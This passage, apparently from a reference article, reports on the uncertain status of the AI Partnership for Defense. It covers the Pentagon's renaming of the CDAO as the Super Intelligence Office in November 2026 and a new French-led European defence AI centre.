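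The Pentagon's internal council on Responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the audit on the small news site Bot Mutiny. CDAO officials blamed other priorities. The CDAO still met with foreign partners during that gap, at the Partnership's June 2025 meeting.

On 13 November 2026 the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. The new name follows an order by President Donald Trump that federal agencies call AI "super intelligence", and does not mean the office has acquired a new kind of technology. Existing programmes and "defense partnerships" would continue "uninterrupted", according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Those partnerships could include the AI Partnership for Defense, but the announcement seems not to have named it.

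The office has also removed information from its website. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the site now lists only two of its leaders, and that Pentagon spokespersons would not describe the rest of the organisation. The CDAO used to publish its accounts of the Partnership's meetings on the same site, under its old address, so a lack of news there is now weaker evidence of inactivity than it once was.

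As of early December 2026, no account of a twelfth meeting or official statement on the forum's future has been found. More than 17 months have passed since the eleventh meeting, longer than any earlier gap between meetings could have been. This casts doubt on whether the Partnership is still active, but is not enough to conclude that it has ended. The sixth and eighth meetings left no known public account, and the same may be true of a twelfth.

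Some members are building a similar forum in Europe. In November 2026 Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden announced plans to join a French-led International Center for Artificial Intelligence in Defence, according to The Express Tribune's *Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden join France* (2026). The centre is meant to share best practices, anticipate advances in the technology and draw on experience from operations, and France has left it open to other "like-minded nations". France, Germany and Sweden already do much of this in the Partnership, to which Italy and Poland do not belong. Unlike the Partnership, the centre is to have founding texts, which the participating countries still have to draft. France wants it fully operational during 2027.
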